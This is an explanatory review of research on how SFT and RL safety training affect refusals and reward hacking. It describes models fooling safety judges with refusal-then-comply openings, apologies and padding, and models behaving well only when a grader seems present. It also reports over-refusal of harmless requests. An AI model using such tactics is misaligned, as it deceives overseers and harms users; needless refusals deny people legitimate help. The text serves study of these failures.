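Opening with a refusal and then giving the harmful content works best when the safety reward depends on a check for phrases. Zhang and colleagues' *AlphaAlign* rewarded answers to harmful requests if they contained a stock refusal phrase. An answer that begins "I can't help with that, but hypothetically the letter might read" would satisfy the check even if the full text of a harmful letter followed.

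If a judge rates harm by how specific and convincing an answer is, a model can earn a better safety score by hedging. "Some colleagues have wondered whether he took the money" is less definite than an accusation, but an employer who read it would still suspect him.

If the kinder answer usually won in the comparisons used to train a reward model, the reward model may score responses higher for stock phrases of concern such as "I'm here to listen", whatever the request. Reinforcement learning would then reward the model being trained for using these phrases everywhere.

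A model can earn a reward that measures only harm by giving vague answers. Kim and colleagues scored replies to harmful prompts with a moderation model, which rates text for harassment, hate, violence and similar topics. If a user asked for a harmful accusation in a workplace conflict, a reply that such conflicts have many sides would score as well as a clear refusal with an offer of help. The vague reply is harmless, but the model may not have learned that the request was wrong, and it might write the accusation when the user asks for more detail. Their separate helpfulness reward on other prompts would at least have penalized a model that was vague about everything.

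### How easily a phrase can sway a judge

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added fixed text before or after each of 300 harmful answers without changing the answers themselves. The table shows how often a judge that had correctly called an answer unsafe called it safe once the text was added.

| Added text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, told to grade only content | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
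|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Reflection on ethics | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Moralizing close | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "For a university course" | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Refusal, then "hypothetically" | 19.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 8.3% | 0.3% |

A plain disclaimer had little effect on the judges' verdicts, and it even led Claude Haiku to catch ten harmful answers it had missed before. A jump in score as large as the one from 0.3 to 0.6 is therefore probably uncommon, at least with these judges. But they gave yes-or-no verdicts, and a graded score can rise without changing the verdict.

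The refusal opening was much more effective against GPT-4o-mini. The original instructions already told the judge that an answer which refuses and then supplies the details is unsafe. Shorter instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for specific, actionable harm removed most of the errors. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the same judge lowered the error rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, so the errors are consistent enough that RL can learn to exploit them.

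The errors were also concentrated in certain subjects. The refusal opening changed 46% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on disinformation and none of its 17 verdicts on malware. A letter full of false claims is closer to disinformation than to malware. The study used small and mid-sized models as judges, and about 60% of the answers broke off mid-sentence, so the exact rates may not hold for a developer's own reward model.

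Apologies can have a still larger effect when a judge compares two answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judges pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. The apologetic version had a net win rate of 97% with GPT-4 Turbo and 83% with GPT-4o. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology. The usual preference for apologies probably arises because refusals in training data often begin with one.

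When the two answers came from different models, adding an apology to one model's answers changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. But the test with identical answers may be more relevant to RL, because a model's samples for one prompt are often similar, so a small bias can change which one scores higher.

Eiras and colleagues put long harmless answers before and after harmful ones, without optimizing the wording, and the share of harmful answers that WildGuard missed rose from 2% to 100%. A model trained with WildGuard as its judge, as in Liu and colleagues' self-play, could in principle learn to pad its answers in the same way.

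### What models have learned to do in training

*Constitutional AI* gives an early example. For its RL stage, Anthropic had a model compare pairs of answers against written principles, then trained a reward model on its choices. After too much RL, the assistant added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most of the hostile prompts, and it could be too harsh with users. The paper doesn't measure how common these habits were. Even so, the models became steadily less harmful on 64 test prompts.

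Anthropic rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and used 16 principles when labelling comparisons. It also capped the labels' confidence at 60% when the feedback model reasoned before choosing. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference implies a gap of $\log(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$ between two answers' scores, while a 60% preference implies a gap of only $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. The smaller gap could help because the model being trained has less to gain from exaggerating whatever the feedback model liked.

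*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also lists overly cautious stock replies among its examples of reward hacking.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured reward gaming directly. They trained models to answer or refuse questions about images, first by SFT and then by RL. One reward scored only the form of the output and favoured refusals, while another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged which answers had gamed the reward.

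| Model size | Reward for form only | Reward that also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 18.3% | 11.9% |

With the form-only reward, the smaller model's reward kept rising while the quality of its answers fell below that of the SFT version. Even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of answers were worse than the SFT model's. On ambiguous questions, the smaller model's gaming rate reached 48.1%. Rewarding references to the image, checked by keyword, made the results slightly worse, because the model could mention objects without using them to reach its answer.

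The form-only reward was deliberately poor, and much of the gaming consisted of needless refusals, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often developers' models game their rewards. It does show that RL on a bad reward can leave a model worse than it was after imitation training, and that using a larger model only partly solves the problem.

Models can also evade a penalty. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalized any reply to a malicious request that contained the tag marking a tool call. The model could still try to call tools without writing the tag, so the researchers added a classifier that checked whether the reply was a refusal.

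Models can also earn reward without doing the task better outside safety training. A model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) had to predict how a computer environment would respond to an action. It learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully", which its judge scored highly. The remedy was to base part of the reward on exact checks by a program. Safety training can use such checks for some actions, such as whether an email was sent, but not for the content of a letter. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used simple games with a hidden safety score. It found that training on the visible reward raised that reward without improving safety, and sometimes made safety worse.

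A reward based only on the final answer may leave harmful reasoning unchanged. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, judged the safety of reasoning and answers separately. On StrongREJECT's harmful requests, the two judgments differed for 26.2% of responses from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and for none from gpt-oss-20b. When an attacker supplied the start of the reasoning, Gemma 4's answers were safe 97.4% of the time, but its reasoning was safe only 52.1% of the time.

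One proposed explanation for safe answers that follow harmful reasoning is RL that rewards only the answers. But the DeepSeek model learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on another model's output, and gpt-oss-20b, which went through RL, was the most consistent. Under attack, a safe answer after harmful reasoning could also be a successful recovery, which other researchers deliberately train models to make, though the harmful reasoning still matters if users can read it.

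### Good behaviour that depends on a grader

A model can also give the answer its developer wants only because it expects a grader to reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to test for this. The study used checkpoints from the RL run that trained the capabilities of OpenAI's o3, without any safety training.

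Two copies of a checkpoint were each trained on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set said that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other said the reverse. Each copy was then given a programming task that it needed a certain editing tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

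| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A test involving falsified records showed the same pattern. Across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints also followed the grader more closely on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Results changed little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and EU law, so the trend seems specific to graders.

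The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested only under that condition would conclude that RL had made the model more honest.

Højmark and colleagues argue that nothing keeps such a model to its developer's intentions when no grader seems present. It could refuse to write the defamatory letter in what looks like a test, then write it in a conversation that seems private. But the experiment always described a grader, so it didn't measure what happens without one. It also covers a single RL run with no safety training, and vigji's repeat on Olmo 3 did not find the effect. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that RL can make good behaviour conditional than that safety RL usually does.

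The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI studied the same run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. They give the example of a setting with sensitive data, where a model might conclude that nobody keeps logs and act differently.

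Later alignment training had mixed effects. On a test about falsified records, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned better reasons for behaving well, or it may just have stopped writing down the old ones. On an impossible programming task, reasoning about graders and oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. This reasoning was rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in one sample.

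### What SFT copies instead

SFT on written examples gives the model no score to raise, so a higher score can't lead it to write a letter with a disclaimer instead of refusing. But the work on shallow refusals suggests that a model can learn to open with an apology better than it learns to judge which requests to refuse.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues also argue that small departures from copied reasoning can build up until the model no longer refuses, though they did not test this separately.

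Copied phrases can also distort comparisons between SFT and RL. A judge that scores apologies as safer will overrate both an SFT model that learned to apologize before everything and an RL model that learned to apologize because apologies earned reward. Its scores can't show which method taught the model more about harm.

Filtering SFT data with a judge reintroduces the reward, because a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring of several answers will keep the letter with the note whenever it is among them.

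SFT can even teach a model to please its grader. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used SFT to train a copy of gpt-oss-120b on examples of this behaviour, in which the reasoning presented pleasing the grader as the model's own aim. The copy then followed graders in most of their tests. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model could plausibly pass on the same tendency by accident.

### Checking for real safety

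The most direct check is to remove the disclaimers, apologies and expressions of concern, then score what is left. In the worked example, the letter's safety score drops back to 0.3 and its reward to 0.27, well below the refusal's. If the gap between the full and stripped scores grows during training, the model is probably earning reward from its phrasing. A note at the top is easy to cut, but removing hedges inside sentences requires rewriting those sentences, which may change what the answer claims.

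Zhou, Ye and colleagues recommend adding text instead. Developers would attach standard phrases to answers before scoring them and report how many verdicts change. The phrases leave the content unchanged, so any change in the verdict is an error. However, this method tests the judge rather than the model.

A second judge is most useful when it has different weaknesses. The university-course framing changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts but only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's, so treating an answer as unsafe if either judge flags it would catch most of these cases. It would also flag more harmless answers, and judges often make the same mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels chosen with the judges' biases in mind were more robust and agreed better with people, but apologies and similar cues still affected them. They also found that judges who agreed more with people weren't necessarily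 less affected by these cues, so developers need to test for both agreement and robustness.

The second judge can also assess something different from what the reward measures. Yuan and colleagues had a model rate how severe and likely the harm from each answer was, without showing it the policy used in training. Among unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, it rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways, but a disclaimer alone probably wouldn't produce that gap if the rater considered what a user could do with the answer.

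As a further check, the same study had three to five people compare each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. But tone can sway people too. Anthropic suspected that its early crowdworkers, asked only to choose the more harmless reply, had rewarded evasive answers. A study could show reviewers each answer first without its disclaimers, then with them.

None of these checks detects a model that behaves well only for a grader, because each answer it gives under observation is safe. Testers have to change what the model believes about being graded. Telling it in the prompt whether it is being graded is unreliable, since some models in Højmark and colleagues' study recognized such statements as a test and chose whatever they thought the testers wanted. Training the model on invented documents avoids some of this problem, but the method took many attempts to get working. If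 the method finds no change in a new model's behavior, the model may not care about graders, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs.

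## What happens to harmless requests?

Safety training teaches a model which requests to refuse and which to answer. If that training generalizes well, the model refuses harmful requests it never saw in training and still answers unfamiliar harmless ones. For example, a model that has learned to refuse to write a letter of false accusations should also refuse when the letter is disguised as a short story, but it should still help someone report a theft they witnessed.

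### Refusals that attach to harmless words

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. A request for a defamatory letter might begin "Can you help me write to my neighbour's employer?", and SFT that pairs it with a refusal can make the model more likely to refuse any request that begins that way. Röttger and colleagues blame exaggerated caution on "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts too strongly to particular alarming words. For example, when asked how to blow up a balloon, one setup of Llama 2 replied that the question was not meaningful.

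*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested this more directly. GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from each harmful training request and kept the rest, so a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. The researchers then ran SFT on a Llama 3 model whose refusals had largely been trained away. The model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before SFT and all of them after SFT on refusals alone. Giving harmless examples 80% of the training weight reduced this only to 71.4%. The model still refused 45.4% of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details.

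All the harmful requests in that training set had the correct label. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) remarks that existing remedies do little to explain why correctly labelled data still leads to needless refusals. A toy model suggests part of the answer. Let the log-odds of refusing be

$$b + w\,h$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, $b$ is a general reluctance to answer and $w$ is sensitivity to harm. On harmful requests $b$ and $w$ have the same effect, so training on those alone raises both equally. Suppose the model starts by refusing 50% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If training brings the first figure to 99%, the second rises to 34%. Only harmless requests can push $b$ back down. This is true of SFT and RL alike.

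### RL without harmless prompts

Kim and colleagues saw the same drift when they ran RL on harmful prompts alone. When asked "How do I shoot a goal in football?", the model reasoned briefly that instructions might help somebody injure another player, then refused. When the SFT warm-up had included some examples with empty reasoning, the RL model refused without any reasoning. A model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts answered the question at length.

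Training on harmless prompts reduces needless refusals only if the reward model gives those refusals low scores, which it failed to do in OpenAI's first RL run on human safety comparisons. The prompts must also be ones the model sometimes refuses. A model asked for a pasta recipe will almost never refuse, so RL has almost no refusals to penalize. If a request merely sounds dangerous, the model may answer five times out of eight and refuse the other three, and RL can then penalize the refusals. Kim and colleagues found that adding such ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

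### Tests of over-refusal

Like XSTest, OR-Bench consists mainly of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but it is much larger, with 80,000 in ten categories. Language models wrote harmful requests, rewrote them as harmless ones that still look toxic, and filtered the results. One prompt asks for a tutorial on setting up a clearly fictional parody account. A smaller "hard" set contains prompts that strong models still tend to refuse. CoCoNot covers many kinds of request that a model shouldn't simply fulfil, not all of them dangerous. Its contrast set contains similar requests that the model should fulfil. FalseReject supplies harmless requests that look toxic, for training as well as testing.

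These tests deliberately concentrate on difficult cases, so a 50% refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard set is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will be refused. Language models also wrote and filtered OR-Bench's prompts, so some that are labeled harmless may not be entirely harmless, and refusing those could be right.

Some models are also trained on the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained both their RL and SFT models on XSTest, so they had to measure over-refusal with CoCoNot instead. Kim and colleagues retrained two models from another project before testing them on XSTest, because the released versions had already been trained on it.

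Refusals are also hard to count. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the model responds to the football question by praising teamwork and inviting further questions, without explaining how to shoot. The response contains none of the roughly twenty phrases that Zhang and colleagues used to detect refusals, so a check for those phrases would count it as help.

### SFT and RL on the same tests

Zhang and colleagues trained their AlphaAlign models on 3,000 harmful prompts, 3,000 ordinary harmless ones and XSTest. They trained their SFT models on about 10,000 harmful prompts, about 15,000 harmless ones and XSTest. The table shows the share of CoCoNot's 379 contrast prompts that each model handled correctly.

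| Model | Original | SFT on refusals | SFT on reasoning | Circuit breakers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 86.5% | 74.9% | 87.3% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.9% | 84.4% | 76.8% | 93.1% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 98.9% | 93.1% |

All three models handled more harmless requests correctly after RL than after either kind of SFT, and they were at least as safe under attack. This is consistent with RL improving their ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since models that had only become less cautious would have been easier to attack. The SFT data had a higher proportion of harmless prompts than the RL data, so the mix of prompts doesn't obviously explain RL's advantage. The reward may explain it, because it directly penalized needless refusals.

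Zhang and colleagues evaluated the RL model every ten steps and kept the best checkpoint, which may have inflated its results. RL's improvement on the original 3-billion-parameter models was only nine prompts, and on the larger Qwen model RL lost twelve. Circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it produces harmful text, did better than RL on two of the three models, though they let somewhat more attacks through. So a developer doesn't necessarily need RL to avoid over-refusal.

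In a separate run that started from a base model and used only the safety reward, over-refusal kept falling during training. So RL doesn't inevitably push a model towards refusing everything, provided the reward penalizes needless refusals.

Kim and colleagues trained models on five mixtures of 2,000 prompts, ranging from 10% to 90% harmful. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and half came from the easier part of OR-Bench. More harmful prompts made the RL models safer but also more likely to refuse XSTest's safe prompts. RL with reasoning had the best trade-off, as it was safer than SFT or DPO at a comparable level of refusal. Even RL without written reasoning did better than SFT with written reasoning.

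Changing the mixture of training prompts hardly affected SFT and DPO, so a developer couldn't easily make a model more cautious with either method by adding harmful prompts. It affected RL much more. RL made the model safer but somewhat less helpful than the checkpoint it started from, though the trade-off was better than with the other methods.

Kim and colleagues also plotted the models' internal representations of harmless XSTest prompts and of attacks found by search. The two groups were furthest apart in the model trained by RL with reasoning. This is weak evidence that this model detects harm better, because the attacks contain odd strings of tokens that could separate them from the harmless prompts regardless of what they request.

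*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compared SFT and RL on the same Llama 3 model, using two sets of harmless training data. The general set had about 22,000 ordinary instructions. The matched set had 248 prompts, made by removing the harmful intent from the harmful training requests. The table gives the share of requests each model refused.

| Test | Start | SFT, general | RL, general | SFT, matched | RL, matched |
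|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary dialogue | 5.0% | 57.2% | 6.7% | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless | 10.0% | 96.0% | 67.0% | 56.0% | 18.0% |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 16.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 59.2% | 57.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 20.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
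| SORRY-Bench, harmful | 14.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 74.7% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful | 15.5% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.9% | 90.3% |

With general data, the SFT model refused to do sums, while the RL model did them all. SFT rarely fails this badly, so the weighting of the refusals may be partly responsible. RL kept refusals from spreading to unrelated requests, but it did not teach the model to recognize harmless requests that look harmful. On those, the RL model was not much better than the SFT model, and it refused nearly everything in OR-Bench's hard set.

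The 248 matched prompts reduced the SFT model's refusals of harmless requests more than 22,000 general prompts did. They also helped when the researchers trained Llama 2 to recover after a harmful opening, the remedy that Qi and colleagues had proposed for shallow refusals. That model refused 51.2% of the mathematics problems when trained with general data and 1.0% with matched data. But the matched data also made every model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The RL model's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 91.8% to 74.7%.

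### Refusals in OpenAI's beneficial-trait study

Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether their trait-trained model scored better on alignment tests simply because it refused more. A grading model classified each response as a refusal, a partial refusal or a non-refusal. On the alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Refusals rose by 33 percentage points on a test of users' emotional reliance on the model and by 16 on deceptive tool use. Many of these prompts ask for something unsafe, so some of the increase was probably appropriate.

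Everyday conversations are a better guide to how the training affects harmless requests. The refusal rate in these conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which would mean 12,000 more refusals per million conversations. The study doesn't report how many of them were mistakes, but harmful requests are presumably uncommon in everyday chat. If one request in a thousand were harmful, and the same training raised refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 99%, it would stop 40 more harmful answers per million requests. There would be about 300 extra refusals for each harmful answer stopped.

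To see whether refusals explained the better scores, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only where neither had refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 14 of the gains were statistically significant. But the average gain was 0.199 on the seven evaluations that measured traits the model had been trained on, and only 0.061 on the other 13.

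Leaving out refusals can raise a model's score without improving any of its answers, if the model refuses the prompts it would have answered badly. This can't explain the gain on the trained traits, where refusals were rare. On the test about power imbalances, for example, the trait-trained model refused 4.0% of prompts. Even if every refusal had replaced an answer worth zero, leaving them out would have raised its score by about 0.03, compared with the actual gain of 0.226.

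Refusals might explain the entire improvement on emotional reliance, because the model refused 40% of those prompts and scored a perfect 1.000 on the rest. On the anti-scheming test, refusals rose by 10 points, while the other answers scored almost the same as the baseline's (0.551 against 0.549). Refusals therefore contributed to some of the improvements, but they can't account for the overall result. Both models were trained with RL, so these figures can't show whether SFT would have led to fewer refusals.

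### A better boundary or a more cautious model?

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, offers a way to separate the two. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. If the model's internal scores for harmful and harmless requests follow normal curves of equal width, a change in caution alone moves $H$ and $F$ together and leaves $d'$ unchanged. A better boundary raises $d'$.

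JailbreakBench suits this calculation because its harmless requests mirror its harmful ones. With matched training data, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* gives $d' = 1.73$ for SFT and 2.56 for RL. SFT caught two more harmful requests out of 100 than RL but refused 38 more harmless ones. Pairing SORRY-Bench's harmful requests with OR-Bench's hard set reverses the order, with 1.18 for SFT and 0.49 for RL. JailbreakBench deserves more weight because nobody designed the other two tests to go together, but one set of 100 pairs shouldn't decide the question.

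Another reason for doubt is that *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* counted refusals by keyword. An SFT model copies stock refusals, which contain the keywords, whereas an RL model may decline in its own words. Unless the RL reward also favoured those keywords, the RL model would seem to refuse less often on both harmless and harmful requests. The table shows this pattern when the data are matched.

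Other results are inconclusive. One of Chen and colleagues' models refused far more of XSTest's safe prompts after GRPO than after SFT on its own answers, which suggests that much of the safety GRPO added was caution. Caution could also explain the higher refusal rates that Jia and colleagues found after RL. OpenAI's o1 improved on both jailbreaks and needless refusals, but OpenAI didn't test an SFT-only version for comparison. Google DeepMind found similar over-refusal in Gemini with and without the later training stages.

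Kim and colleagues' curves are the best evidence that RL can better place the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, and Zhang and colleagues' results support this. In both studies, the SFT models were trained to imitate answers they hadn't written, and the RL reward favoured useful answers to harmless prompts. RL with such a reward probably draws a better boundary than imitating those answers does. The evidence that it would beat SFT on a model's own good answers is much weaker, and Chen and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt it.

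A decisive experiment would repeat the matched comparison of RL with SFT on the model's own approved answers, adding harmless prompts close to the boundary and varying the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. It would then test the models on new pairs of requests that differ only in what makes one of them harmful, such as asking for a letter to report a theft the user saw or one the user invented. People would judge whether each answer helped, because a phrase check would miss replies like the one about football.

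It would also need a large sample of everyday conversations. To detect a rise in refusals from 1.5% to 2.7% with 80% power, testers would need about 2,200 conversations per model, almost nine times the number of safe prompts in XSTest.
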